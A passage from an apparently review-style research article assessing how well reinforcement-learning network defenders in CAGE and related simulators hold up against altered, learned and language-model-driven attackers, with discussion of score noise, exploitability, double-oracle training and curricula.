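The new action probabilities add 129 points to KEEP's loss, about 14% of the total increase. The other 86% appears only as the attacker returns more often to machines it already controls. Rice and colleagues did not test these more frequent returns with the standard action probabilities, so the split depends on the order in which they made the changes. Even so, the largest effect comes from how the attacker chooses which machine to act on next, which ATT&CK does not describe.

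Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight hand-written attackers from Trident, Masukawa and colleagues' framework. KEEP did better against seven of them than against the standard attacker, with scores from −98.52 to −165.87, and slightly worse against the eighth, with −205.66. The rule for choosing the attacker's actions can therefore change a great deal with little or no loss in the defender's score. Wrecker does so much damage because it concentrates on the actions that the reward penalises.

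### How much of the loss to Wrecker was avoidable

Wrecker would probably be harder than the standard attacker for any defender. It takes two turns to stop a service, while *Restore* takes five, so an attacker that goes straight back to a machine it controls can often do damage before *Restore* finishes, even if the defender starts it promptly. Part of the 928-point drop in performance is therefore probably due to the harder attacker rather than to any failure to generalise.

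To see how much of the damage was preventable in principle, Rice and colleagues wrote a simple defender that sees the true state of the network. It restores any compromised machine under its protection, but each machine at most once every 30 turns. Against Wrecker it scored −274.88, losing 841 fewer points than KEEP and 568 fewer than H-MARL Expert.

This defender attempted 73.8 restorations per episode, about as many as the 74.0 that KEEP carried out, so the difference lies in which machines they restored and when. KEEP often has to guess which machines the attacker holds. Even against the standard attacker, only 45.6% of its restorations were of machines that the attacker still held just before the restoration finished.

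No real defender sees the true state, so −274.88 is a poor estimate of what a better-trained defender could achieve. Real defenders have to rely on alerts, which are weak evidence. Rice and colleagues flagged each machine that raised an alert and kept the flag until the defender cleaned or restored the machine. In games against Wrecker, the attacker was present on only 27.9% of flagged machines on average, compared with 20.1% of all protected machines. More than half of the compromised machines were not flagged.

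They then let a hand-written supervisor override KEEP up to 77 times per episode. When the supervisor could see the true state, KEEP's score against Wrecker improved from −1,115.65 to −874.27. When it had to rely on the flags, the score improved only to −1,080.73, a difference that could be due to chance. A better way of combining alerts might help, but much of the advantage of seeing the true state may be unavailable to an ordinary defender.

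H-MARL Expert is a more realistic comparison because it also has to work from alerts. Over six repeated evaluations, it averaged −883.09 against Wrecker, while KEEP averaged −1,143.49. At least 260 points of KEEP's loss therefore look avoidable without perfect information. H-MARL Expert also led by about 51 points against the standard attacker, so part of that gap existed before the attacker changed.

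Further training recovered much less. Rice and colleagues continued training KEEP, now against Wrecker itself, in three separate runs. The average gains were 25.5, 72.4 and 109.3 points, so most of the 928-point loss remained. KEEP's design or its alerts may leave little room for improvement, or a policy that has already settled on one way of defending may need a different kind of training to change. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

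The paper reports how the defender that sees the true state scored against Wrecker but not against the standard attacker, and how the defender that does nothing scored against the standard attacker (−6,592.68) but not against Wrecker. Running both defenders against both attackers would show more directly how much harder Wrecker is to defend against, as Wolk and colleagues' untrained defenders did for RandomMeander.

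### How far CAGE 4 scores can be trusted

Rice and colleagues audited the CAGE 4 benchmark and found several problems with using its scores to measure a defender's skill. The published scores are reproducible, however. Averaged over several evaluations, KEEP scored −191.34, compared with a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34, compared with −129.53.

A single evaluation is noisier than it looks, however. Programs make random choices from a starting number called a seed, and using the same seed again reproduces the same choices. The official evaluation script sets a seed for the network but not for the defender, which picks its actions at random from the probabilities its policy gives. For KEEP against the standard attacker, this random picking accounts for 88.9% of the variance between episodes. Its standard deviation within a given network is 59.39 points, and the standard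 deviation between networks is 21.03. An average over 100 episodes therefore has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{59.39^2 + 21.03^2}{100}} \approx 6.3$$

points. Against Wrecker, the standard error is about 32. The leading two entries in the competition were only 4.65 points apart, so if their scores are as noisy as KEEP's, nobody can tell which was better. The losses to Wrecker are far too large for this noise to explain.

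How the defender chooses an action from its probabilities matters even more. When KEEP always took its most probable action instead of sampling from those probabilities, its score against the standard attacker fell from −187.32 to −552.22. That is slightly worse than its normal score against the attacker that puts 16% of its weight on machines it already controls. A researcher who changed both this setting and the attacker could easily attribute the whole drop to the attacker.

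The score also includes a penalty not listed in the competition's reward tables: 1 point each time a defender orders a *Restore*. Against the standard attacker, this penalty makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's, and accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between them. Most of H-MARL Expert's apparent lead thus corresponds to ordering fewer restorations, although those orders also affect the rest of the score. Against Wrecker, the penalty makes up only 6.6% of KEEP's loss and 4.9% of H-MARL Expert's.

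Actions in CAGE 4 last several turns, and the simulator silently discards any order sent to a defender that is still busy, but it still deducts points for a discarded *Restore*. KEEP and H-MARL Expert both check whether they are busy before acting, although the competition's documented observation does not include this information. When Rice and colleagues switched the checks off, KEEP lost another 99.58 points and H-MARL Expert another 145.98. H-MARL Expert's behaviour on the network did not change, so its entire extra loss came from penalties for discarded orders. CAGE 2 does not have this problem because every action takes one turn.

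Scores also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from scratch after repairing two faults in the published training code. Three runs that differed only in their seeds scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97 against the standard attacker. The best and worst runs differ by 127 points, almost as much as KEEP lost when the attacker switched to Wrecker's action probabilities. Some of the spread may reflect how fast each run learned, because two of the three were still improving when training stopped.

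The same uncertainty affects training against an altered attacker. In three runs that continued KEEP's training against the attacker with a 32% weight, one defender improved by 69.8 points on average and the others got worse by 52.1 and 124.2. A researcher with only one run could have reported that the extra training helped or that it did harm.

Tests that change only the attacker are more reliable than comparisons between defenders, because the policy, the scoring rule and the starting networks stay the same. The drop from −187 to −1,116 is therefore solid evidence about the published version of KEEP. Rice and colleagues did not run their newly trained versions against Wrecker, so it is unknown whether other policies trained the same way would lose as much.

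## Attackers trained against a fixed defender

Rice and colleagues wrote Wrecker by hand, but a person may not think of the attack that a given defender handles worst. A more systematic method is to freeze the defender and train an attacker against it. If $\pi$ is the defender's policy and $c$ the attacker's rule, the search looks for

$$c^* = \arg\min_c J(\pi, c)$$

which game theorists call a best response to $\pi$. The frozen defender becomes part of the attacker's environment, just as a scripted attacker is part of the defender's, so the same learning algorithms work for both.

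*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes computing an exact best response in a large network-defence game as intractable. Researchers therefore train approximate ones. The damage a trained attacker does is a lower bound on the damage the worst possible attacker could do. A search for attackers can therefore prove that the defender has a weakness, but a poor search may miss one. The search also lets the attacker practise against the exact defender it will face for thousands of games, which few real intruders can do.

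### A language model that writes attack strategies

Masukawa and colleagues built their Trident attacker around a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model reads a summary of an earlier game and proposes a strategy. A second model turns the strategy into a short program, which plays a full episode against the frozen defender. Reinforcement learning then makes the more successful strategies more likely. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each defender.

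The program cannot add actions. In CAGE 4 it changes the stock script's probabilities, which machines the script favours and how the script updates its records. In Cyberwheel it replaces the rule for choosing the next target. The ATT&CK techniques stay the same, so any extra damage comes from strategy.

The attacker is rewarded for milestones such as gaining administrator access or stopping a service, not directly for lowering the defender's score. In CAGE 4, the attacker's reward and the defender's score are strongly correlated (−0.87 to −0.94), but the attacker that reaches the most milestones is not necessarily the one that lowers the defender's score most.

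The table gives the defenders' average scores. The PPO attacker is an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker that Masukawa and colleagues also trained separately against each defender. The untrained model is Trident's language model before any training.

| Defender | Stock attacker | PPO attacker | Untrained model | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph defender (CAGE 4) | −202.3 | −311.1 | −498.7 | −2,083.7 |
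| H-MARL Expert (CAGE 4) | −132.6 | −271.9 | −598.1 | −849.9 |
| Second H-MARL defender (CAGE 4) | −940.9 | −314.5 | −1,701.0 | −2,241.7 |
| Five separately trained PPO agents (CAGE 4) | −171.1 | −262.1 | −435.8 | −1,716.7 |
| PPO defender (Cyberwheel) | 4,574.6 | −66.4 | 2,107.8 | 35.7 |

Every defender did far worse against Trident than against the stock attacker. The second H-MARL defender was already weak against the stock attacker, losing 941 points.

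The Cyberwheel score mainly reflects how well the defender diverts attacks to decoys, and Cyberwheel's stock attacker goes after servers in the order it finds them. The fall from 4,575 to 36 shows that Trident's attacker stopped giving the defender rewards for diverting attacks to decoys, but not how many real servers the attacker disrupted, which the results table omits.

Masukawa and colleagues used a reward that strongly pushed the attacker to avoid decoys, although they present this behaviour as something the attacker discovered on its own. The attacker lost 0.5 points for each contact with a decoy and gained 0.2 for each successful disruption. When the researchers removed the penalty, the attacker's and defender's scores rose together, because the attacker earned rewards for disrupting decoys and the defender earned rewards for fooling it.

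### Why an average of 628% misleads

Masukawa and colleagues summarise the CAGE 4 results as an average degradation of 628%. For each defender, they calculate

$$\text{Degradation} = \frac{J(\pi, c) - J(\pi, c')}{|J(\pi, c)|}$$

where $c$ is the stock attacker and $c'$ is Trident, and then average the four percentages. If a score is positive and cannot fall below zero, its degradation can never exceed 100%, so 628% sounds worse than total failure. CAGE 4 scores are negative and have no such floor. A degradation of 100% there means only that the defender's loss has doubled.

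The percentage also makes good defenders look more fragile, because they start from a smaller loss. H-MARL Expert lost 717 more points to Trident than to the stock attacker, a degradation of 541%, while the second H-MARL defender lost 1,301 more, a degradation of 138%. H-MARL Expert therefore looks about four times as fragile, even though it lost fewer extra points and finished with the best score of the four. Adding up the four defenders' losses before dividing gives an increase of 376%.

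Small changes in scoring can change the percentage a lot. Against Wrecker, the published KEEP defender's loss rises by 496%. Leaving out the penalty for ordering a *Restore* would hardly change the drop in points, but it would raise the percentage to about 850%, because that penalty makes up two-fifths of the small loss in the denominator.

Comparing each defender's loss with the loss under no defence is more informative. Rice and colleagues found that a CAGE 4 defender that does nothing scores −6,592.68 against the stock attacker. The graph defender's loss rises from 3% to 32% of that figure, and H-MARL Expert's rises from 2% to 13%. Both are serious failures, though both defenders probably still prevent a lot of damage. These percentages are only approximate, since nobody has reported how an undefended network fares against Trident.

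### When the search itself fails

The damage an attacker learns to do depends heavily on the search method. Masukawa and colleagues trained the PPO attacker for 4 million turns against each defender, compared with 1.2 million for Trident in CAGE 4. It still did much less damage than Trident to all four CAGE 4 defenders. In Cyberwheel it did slightly more damage than Trident, pushing the defender's score down to −66. Testing with only one of these methods would therefore have underestimated the weakness of at least one defender.

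The second H-MARL defender scored better against the PPO attacker (−315) than against the stock script (−941). The PPO attacker had the same actions available as the script and used the same records of its progress, so it could in principle have learned to do something similar. A true best response would have done at least as much damage as the script. The defender's better score is therefore evidence that the attacker's training failed, not that the defender is good.

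One possible reason the PPO attacker failed is that it had to choose from a long list of combinations of actions and machines, many of them invalid at any given moment, and an invalid choice wasted the turn. Trident avoided this problem because the stock script's code carried out Trident's strategies.

Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation*, report an even larger gap between search methods. They also attacked a frozen H-MARL Expert in CAGE 4. In their attacker, a language model with fixed weights suggests a goal every 20 turns, and a PPO policy picks the individual actions. The best version compromised at least one machine in each of the 200 test episodes. A PPO policy without the language model never compromised any, because it had learned to repeat a single reconnaissance action.

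Shaikh and colleagues caution that they designed the reward for the combined system and did not tune it for PPO alone. This caution is warranted, because Masukawa and colleagues' PPO attacker doubled the loss of the same defender, H-MARL Expert. A researcher who had run only the failed PPO attacker could have wrongly concluded that this defender was impossible to break.

The 200 successes are weaker evidence about the defender than they seem. An attacker succeeds by compromising just one machine in 500 turns, and the definition does not exclude machines in the contractor network, which no CAGE 4 defender protects. The evaluation also does not report the defender's score or the stock attacker's success rate, and the stock attacker might well compromise a machine in every episode too.

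### Trident and the hand-altered script

H-MARL Expert allows a rough comparison between automated search and human guesswork. It scored −849.85 against Trident and −842.76 against Wrecker. The Trident figure averages three training runs with 500 test episodes each, while the Wrecker figure comes from 100 episodes. Repeated evaluations against Wrecker averaged −883.09. But the two groups report similar scores for H-MARL Expert against the stock attacker, so differences in their set-ups are unlikely to hide a large gap between the two results.

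The two attackers may also work similarly. In the example strategy Masukawa and colleagues published, Trident's attacker gives more weight to machines it already has access to, and the most to those where it has administrator access. Wrecker does most of its extra damage by returning to machines it controls. Trident seems to have rediscovered a weakness that a knowledgeable person could find by thinking about what the reward penalises.

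H-MARL Expert can score lower than either of these results. To test part of their design, Masukawa and colleagues also trained versions of Trident that gave the second model only one attempt at writing a working program. The three runs brought H-MARL Expert down to −646, −1,358 and −741. They treat the −1,358 run as an outlier, which is reasonable for judging whether a training method is reliable. For judging the defender's robustness, however, that run is the most important of the three, because it shows that an attacker limited to the original actions can push H-MARL Expert's score about 500 points below the headline result.

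The graph defender lost far more to Trident (−2,084) than KEEP lost to Wrecker (−1,116), but the two defenders were different policies. Masukawa and colleagues retrained the graph defender from KEEP's public code, while Rice and colleagues tested the published version. Rice and colleagues also found that the retrained policy in Trident's repository has a larger network than the Trident paper describes, and different training settings, although it is unclear whether that policy produced the published scores. The 968-point difference could reflect a better attacker, a more fragile defender or both.

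The untrained language model gives some idea of how specific each attack is to its defender. It reads the same kind of summaries as Trident but has not been trained against the defender. It causes 65% of the extra loss that Trident causes against H-MARL Expert, but only 16% against the graph defender. These figures somewhat overstate the untrained model's performance, because its averages leave out programs that failed to run and Trident's include them.

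Most of H-MARL Expert's loss therefore does not depend on the attacker having trained against it. The graph defender's loss does depend on the attacker's training, but the attacker could have learned either to exploit patterns in that defender's behaviour or simply to attack well. Testing each attacker against the other defender would help show which it learned. If the attacker trained against the graph defender did as much damage to H-MARL Expert as H-MARL Expert's own attacker, it would be a strong attacker in general. The published results do not include this test.

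### New actions and new strategies

Trident rearranges actions that the defenders already faced in training. Potteiger and colleagues, working in CAGE 2, also gave the attacker two capabilities that were missing from training, denial of service and the stealthy exploit described earlier. They added these separately and together. Denial of service floods a machine's services, but the attacker cannot advance on that machine while flooding it, so flooding is mainly useful as a diversion. Routine monitoring usually misses the stealthy exploit.

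Both additions fit existing ATT&CK categories. The framework lists denial of service under the tactic Impact, though CAGE 2's designers left it out. The stealthy exploit would be a new procedure under T1210, a technique the defenders had faced throughout training.

The defenders were CardiffUni, with its two specialists, and the CAGE 2 version of the graph-based KEEP. Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers with PPO, using two kinds of reward. The ordinary reward is based on the points the defender loses. The staged reward gives the attacker credit for moving into the enterprise subnet, then for reaching the operational server, and then for continuing to disrupt it. If denial of service is available, the staged reward first encourages the attacker to flood three machines.

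Each attacker was trained four times, for 1.25 million turns per run, and the most successful of the four versions was kept. The table shows the share of turns in which the attacker disrupted the operational server, averaged over 1,000 episodes. BLine and Meander never succeed against either defender.

| Attacker's actions | CardiffUni, ordinary reward | CardiffUni, staged reward | KEEP, ordinary reward | KEEP, staged reward |
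|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| With denial of service | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.43 |
| With the stealthy exploit | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| With both | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

CardiffUni fails even against a learned attacker that has only the same actions as BLine and Meander. This attacker disrupts the server in 66% of turns, and new actions raise this to at most 72%. Modelling every technique correctly would not have been enough to protect CardiffUni, because its training covered only two ways of ordering them. King and colleagues had already found that a slower Meander makes CardiffUni choose the wrong specialist. The learned attacker may exploit the same flaw, although Potteiger and colleagues do not examine how the attacker succeeds.

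KEEP shows the opposite pattern. No attacker trained with the original actions disrupted the server, but either new action was enough to make KEEP fail. A defender can therefore cope with unfamiliar strategies and still fail against an unfamiliar technique or procedure. Training against more orderings of the original actions would have fixed CardiffUni's problem more directly than KEEP's.

The contrast is less clear than the zeros suggest. With the original actions, the learned attacker never reached its main goal, but it still lowered KEEP's score to −42.1, compared with −14.9 against BLine and −16.8 against Meander. KEEP therefore has some weakness to new strategies, and a better search might have found an attacker that succeeds.

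A search can easily miss such an attacker. Against CardiffUni, PPO found an attacker that succeeded in 3% of turns when trained with the ordinary reward, and one that succeeded in 66% when trained with the staged reward and the same actions. If Potteiger and colleagues had tried only the ordinary reward, CardiffUni would have looked almost as safe as KEEP.

The staged reward also has limits. A perfect attacker's success could not fall when denial of service becomes available, because it could ignore the new action. Yet success against CardiffUni falls from 0.66 to 0.61, and success against KEEP falls from 0.71 to 0.63 when denial of service is added to the stealthy exploit. The instruction to flood three machines first may have slowed the attacker. The worst case is at least as bad as the higher figure in each pair.

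### Retraining KEEP against the learned attacker

Potteiger and colleagues then froze the attackers and retrained KEEP against a mixture of BLine, Meander and the learned attacker. They did this separately for each set of actions. They left CardiffUni out because its rule for choosing a specialist does not fit their training method.

| Attacker's actions | Learned attacker, before | Learned attacker, after | BLine, after | Meander, after |
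|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| With denial of service | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| With the stealthy exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| With both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

With both new actions, KEEP's score against the learned attacker recovered from −894.1 to −39.7, and the attacker's success fell from 0.63 to 0. However, KEEP lost 6.3 more points against BLine than before and 2.0 more against Meander. The largest extra loss in the table was 10 points, against BLine, after KEEP trained against the stealthy exploit alone. Losing 10 more points over a 100-turn episode is minor compared with losing several hundred.

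These figures are unusually good evidence that the original policy defended badly, not that the attacker was unstoppable. The retrained policy receives the same kind of alerts and has the same actions as the original, so the 854-point gap between their scores is a lower bound on the original's regret against this attacker. The original scored 879 points lower against this attacker than against BLine. Its regret against BLine was at most 14.9, because the best possible score is 0. The increase in regret therefore accounts for at least 839 of the 879 points, or 95%.

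KEEP evidently learned to defend against the stealthy exploit even though the exploit removes most of the alerts. It may now place decoys earlier or restore important machines without waiting for an alert, but Potteiger and colleagues do not compare its actions before and after retraining.

Retraining gained only 6.2 points against the attacker with the original actions, which suggests that part of that loss is hard to avoid. It also helped little in CAGE 4, where further training against Wrecker recovered at most 109 of the 928 points that KEEP had lost. The large recovery in CAGE 2 may depend on the smaller network, the attacker or the training method.

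Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained defender against the same attacker it had trained against. They did not freeze the new policy and train a new attacker against it, so its worst case is unknown. The two-host example from the theory section shows how a retrained defender could still be exploited. A defender that always protects A loses 10 to an attacker that always hits B. After retraining against that attacker, it always protects B and loses nothing, but a new attacker would switch to A and the defender would lose 10 again.

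KEEP's training mixture included BLine and Meander, which makes such a complete reversal less likely, but neither script uses the new actions. The original policy also looked excellent until somebody trained an attacker against it. An easier test was also available, because Potteiger and colleagues had already trained other attackers against the original KEEP. One of these, a variant with the staged reward, succeeded in 60% of turns when it had both new actions. Scores against those attackers would have shown whether KEEP had learned to resist the new actions in general or only one way of using them.

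### Measuring exploitability

Game theory offers a way to put the attacker's search and the defender's retraining on one scale. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, define exploitability for a pool of defender policies and a pool of attacker policies. Let $D$ and $A$ be tables of the average payoffs to the defender and the attacker for every pairing, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which each side picks its policies. Exploitability is then

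$$\varepsilon(p, q) = \max\Big\{\max_i\,(Dq)_i - p^\top D q,\;\; \max_j\,(Ap)_j - q^\top A p\Big\}$$

The expression with $D$ is the defender's regret against the current mixture of attackers, counting only the defenders in the pool. The expression with $A$ is the most the attacker could gain by switching to a different policy. If both are zero, neither side can improve by changing alone, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In the two-host example, the 50/50 defence and an attacker that hits each host half the time are in equilibrium, because the average loss stays at 5 if either side alone changes its strategy.

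The experiments with KEEP cover part of this calculation. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, switching from BLine to the learned attacker raised the attacker's score by at least 879 points. Retraining reduced KEEP's regret against the learned attacker by at least 854 points, so the regret was at least that large beforehand. The experiments did not measure how much the attacker could gain by adapting to the retrained policy, so it is unknown whether retraining made KEEP less exploitable or moved the weakness somewhere else.

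A full analysis trains both sides repeatedly, as in the double-oracle method. Researchers start with a few policies for each side and compute the equilibrium between them. They then train a new best response to each side's equilibrium mix of policies and add it to the other side's set. They stop when neither new policy improves on the equilibrium. Because the attacker's training is approximate, there may still be a better attacker that the search didn't find.

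Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, apply the double-oracle method to defenders trained by deep reinforcement learning. They extend it so that several learning algorithms can supply the best responses in each round. This is useful because an estimate of exploitability that relies on a single algorithm misses any attacks that algorithm fails to find. In Trident's results, the language model found the more damaging attacks in CAGE 4, while PPO found the slightly more damaging one in Cyberwheel.

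Palmer and colleagues also address the cost of training so many policies. They use potential-based reward shaping, which speeds up learning by adding a bonus at each turn. In its standard form, the bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is the designer's estimate of how promising a state is. Over an episode of $T$ turns, the discounted bonuses add up to

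$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end of the episode, the total bonus depends only on the starting state, which the policy cannot influence. The bonus can therefore guide the search without changing which policy is best. A reward for flooding three machines lacks this guarantee and can lead the attacker to flood machines even when a direct attack would do more damage.

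Evaluating the policies also takes a lot of computation. Thirty defenders and thirty attackers make 900 pairings, each of which needs many simulated episodes. Lanier and colleagues simulate only some pairings and predict the rest with a model trained on earlier results. Under a standard bound, if no estimated payoff is wrong by more than $\tau$, an equilibrium of the estimated game has an exploitability of at most $2\tau$ in the true one. Lanier and colleagues prove a tighter bound that weights each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium strategy uses the policy concerned. An inaccurate estimate for an attacker that the equilibrium never uses therefore does not add to the defender's regret.

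Their method produced less exploitable strategies than the other methods tested at the smallest simulation budget, both on CyGym, a network-defence simulator, and on a new game in which the hosts are AI agents. These tests compared ways of allocating a simulation budget, so they don't show how exploitable KEEP or H-MARL Expert is. The bound also applies only to policies in the pool. An attacker outside the pool can still do better, which is why the double-oracle method keeps training new ones.

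Even an exact equilibrium covers only the actions in the simulator. Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers with CAGE 2's original actions, and KEEP stopped all of them from reaching the operational server. When one exploit became harder to detect, KEEP lost control of that server in 71% of turns. A calculation of exploitability for the original game could not have included that attack, however many policies the researchers trained.

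## Experiments that broaden the defender's training

If narrow training causes these failures, broader training should reduce them. Retraining KEEP against a learned attacker in CAGE 2 recovered nearly all the points it had lost, but Potteiger and colleagues tested it on the same attacker. A harder test is to train the defender on a wide range of attacks and evaluate it on one left out of training. The result is most informative if the held-out attacker does something new, rather than recombining actions the defender has already faced, and if researchers then train an attacker against the improved defender, but few published experiments do either.

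### FARLAND's curriculum

The group behind FARLAND borrowed open-ended learning, in which an agent practises many different tasks so that it can cope with ones it hasn't trained on. *Generating Experiences for Autonomous Network Defense* (2023), a conference poster, reported preliminary results suggesting that this training might make defenders more robust. Molina-Markham and colleagues published the fuller experiments in 2025.

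Each task is a pair $(N, G)$, where $N$ covers the starting network and the behaviour of its users and attackers, and $G$ is what the defender has to achieve. The training tasks vary in the number of hosts and subnets, how many hosts start out compromised, the attacker's goal, how far the attacker departs from its usual behaviour, how long the defender must hold out, and which of 43 goals the defender pursues. They form a curriculum, a sequence that becomes harder when the defender's average score reaches a set level and easier when it falls below a set level.

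Skills carry over between tasks only if the defender's inputs and actions stay the same. A network of 200 hosts would normally give the defender about 3,000 actions, and a smaller network would give it fewer. The researchers therefore use general actions, such as isolating whichever host the intrusion detector has flagged, and separate code works out which host that is. In a comparison where the defender had to specify the host itself, learning stalled. General actions also let a defender stop an unfamiliar attack without recognising it, provided the detector flags the right host. Some of the defender's apparent ability to generalise may therefore come from the detector.

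The goals share one reward scale, from 0 to 1:

$$r(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-x^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}g$$

where $g$ is 1 if the defender met its goal and 0 if it did not, and $x$ measures disruption. In one example, the goal is to trick the attacker into believing it has succeeded when it has compromised only decoys, or to do nothing if there is no attack. Here $x$ adds the share of turns on which the defender intervened to the share of network operations that went badly. Meeting the goal with $x = 0.5$ earns 0.89, and failing without any disruption earns 0.5.

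One defender trained on a variety of tasks, including data theft and ransomware, but never on the held-out attack, a denial-of-service attack from a single machine. A second defender trained only on that attack. Each then defended a 200-host network against it for 100 episodes, and the defender with the varied training did better.

The specialist that the varied defender beat at its own task was probably far from the best possible. It trained at a fixed difficulty from the start, and both defenders trained for 5 million steps. The result is good evidence that a curriculum helps a defender learn, but weaker evidence that variety does. A specialist trained first on easier versions of the same attack would be a better control and would give a better estimate of the varied defender's regret.

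It is also unclear how new the attack was to the defender. The list of attacker goals available in training includes distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood a target at once. If the defender had trained on that, one machine flooding a target would be a milder version of an attack it had already seen. Even if it had not, the same few responses (isolating a host, rebuilding it or moving it to a honey network) apply to all these attacks. Molina-Markham and colleagues acknowledge that their range of tasks is not yet vast, and leave adding many more ATT&CK techniques to future work.

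When there was no attack, the defender trained on a fixed task kept the network running better for its users than the more broadly trained defender did. An organisation whose network is rarely attacked might reasonably prefer the fixed-task defender.

Varying the training tasks was not enough on its own. When the researchers drew tasks at random from the whole range, the defender mostly met tasks of medium difficulty. When they made small changes to tasks without regard to difficulty, it earned higher average rewards, but on easier tasks. The defender mastered the largest networks when the curriculum pushed it towards harder tasks.

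Nobody appears to have trained an attacker against the resulting defender. The attackers it faced deviated from their scripts with probabilities the designers set, so they did not look for the defender's mistakes. Molina-Markham and colleagues themselves conclude that protecting a learned defender will take more than training it on a broader set of tasks.

In the later paper *Toward World Models for Network Defense*, Molina-Markham, Potteiger and colleagues describe broader training as only a partial solution and try to make the simulated users more realistic. They train language models on records from FARLAND's emulator to generate user activity and the logs it would leave, and use the simulator's rules to check that the two are consistent. They are still comparing defenders trained this way with earlier ones. More realistic users should make it harder for a defender to succeed by spotting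 artificial traffic, but they do not widen the range of attackers.

### Mixing attackers and merging specialists

A simpler remedy is to train against several attackers. *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) uses two in the Yawning Titan simulator. One behaves like ransomware and earns its reward by controlling at least 80% of the network. The other targets data on a single valuable machine. Both have the same five actions and learn while the defender learns. The defender's alerts catch 60% of the attacker's activity and wrongly flag 10% of harmless activity.

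The researchers trained four defenders. Two trained against a single attacker each, and a third trained against one of the two attackers, chosen at random each round. The fourth also trained against both, but it had two sub-policies and a manager that chose between them at regular intervals. Defenders trained on one attacker kept some of their ability against the other, and those trained on both did better on average. In this test, the attacker that a defender had not trained against had a new goal but no new actions.

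The scores Galinkin and colleagues report do not really support their description of the result as a robust defender. The defender with a manager had the best mean score across both attackers, 383. On the interquartile mean, which ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, the third defender was best with −326. A win earns 5,000 points, and a defender's actions can deduct at most 5,000 in a game, so it can score below zero only in a game it loses. Even the best defender on this measure must therefore have lost many games. The defenders trained on both attackers also had lower mean scores against the data thief than the specialist trained against it.

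Another approach is to train specialist defenders first and then merge them. Farooq and Kunz (2025), in *Combining Supervised and Reinforcement Learning to Build a Generic Defensive Cyber Agent*, trained one CAGE 2 defender against BLine and another against Meander, for 100,000 turns each. They recorded 10,000 of each specialist's decisions, shuffled the two sets together and trained a single network to predict the action from the observation.

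The right action for a given observation can depend on the attacker, so it is hard to imitate both specialists at once. The best merged defender uses a variational autoencoder, which is meant to reduce this problem. This network compresses the 52-bit observation into 18 numbers, with some randomness added. The table shows the sum of each defender's average scores against the two scripts in 100-turn episodes.

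| Defender | Total for BLine and Meander |
|---|---|
| BLine specialist | −140.88 |
| Meander specialist | −122.96 |
| BLine specialist, retrained on Meander | −151.33 |
| Meander specialist, retrained on BLine | −198.75 |
| Selector that picks the wrong specialist 5% of the time | −117.60 |
| Selector that picks the wrong specialist 20% of the time | −127.43 |
| Best merged defender | −110.90 |

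Retraining a specialist on the other attacker made its total worse than leaving it alone. Farooq and Kunz attribute this to forgetting, in which the network overwrites what it learned about the old attacker as it adjusts to the new one. Shuffling the examples avoids the problem because examples of both attackers keep appearing throughout training. Training on one attacker after another does not always cause forgetting, though. Wolk and colleagues also trained a single policy this way, and it was among their best defenders against both Meander and the unfamiliar RandomMeander.

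All the defenders in the table are weak by CAGE 2 standards. Wolk and colleagues' best ensemble has a total of about −31, so the merged defender loses more than three times as many points. Farooq and Kunz also tested on new network layouts, where at least one merged defender always had the best total, but they never tested on a third attacker. Their experiment shows that one merged defender can replace two specialists, but not that it can handle an attacker neither specialist knew. It is unlikely to learn this by imitation, because it has no examples from situations the specialists never reached.

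A defender trained against a mixture of two attackers may just memorise both, as the drop in Tuned PPO's score against RandomMeander suggests. Mujtaba and colleagues trained a defender against an attacker that switches at random between two lists of targets, which varies the attacker's goals but adds little variety to its methods.

### Training attacker and defender together

Designers can avoid listing attackers by hand if the attacker learns too, but the two sides can then cycle through the same policies. If each side in the two-host example always trains against the other's latest policy, the defender follows the attacker back and forth between A and B. Each round of retraining looks like progress in a training log, but the defender never becomes harder to exploit.

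In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens in CAGE 4 when the attacker and defender both adapt. They used evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of policies, copy the better ones with random changes and discard the rest. Some policies were tables of action probabilities, like the standard CAGE 4 attacker's, and others were short programs. In one variant, a language model proposed the changes to the programs. For comparison, they also evolved each side against a fixed opponent.

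When both sides evolved, their scores fluctuated, and neither side scored as high or as low as it did when only one side evolved. The evolving side also held its best scores for longer against a fixed opponent. This pattern appeared across the algorithms and policy types.

The lower peaks do not show that joint training produced worse defenders, because the attackers were improving too. Finding out which kind of defender is better would require testing both against the same attackers. The fluctuations are consistent with cycling but could also be noise, since the populations had only ten members, episodes lasted 75 turns instead of CAGE 4's usual 500, and each pairing played only twice. Hemberg and colleagues also scored each policy only against the current opposing population, so retaining the ability to beat attackers that had died out did not raise a defender's score.

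The standard way to stop the cycle is to keep old policies, as the double-oracle method does. The defender trains against the equilibrium mix of the attackers found so far, which can include some it has already learned to beat.

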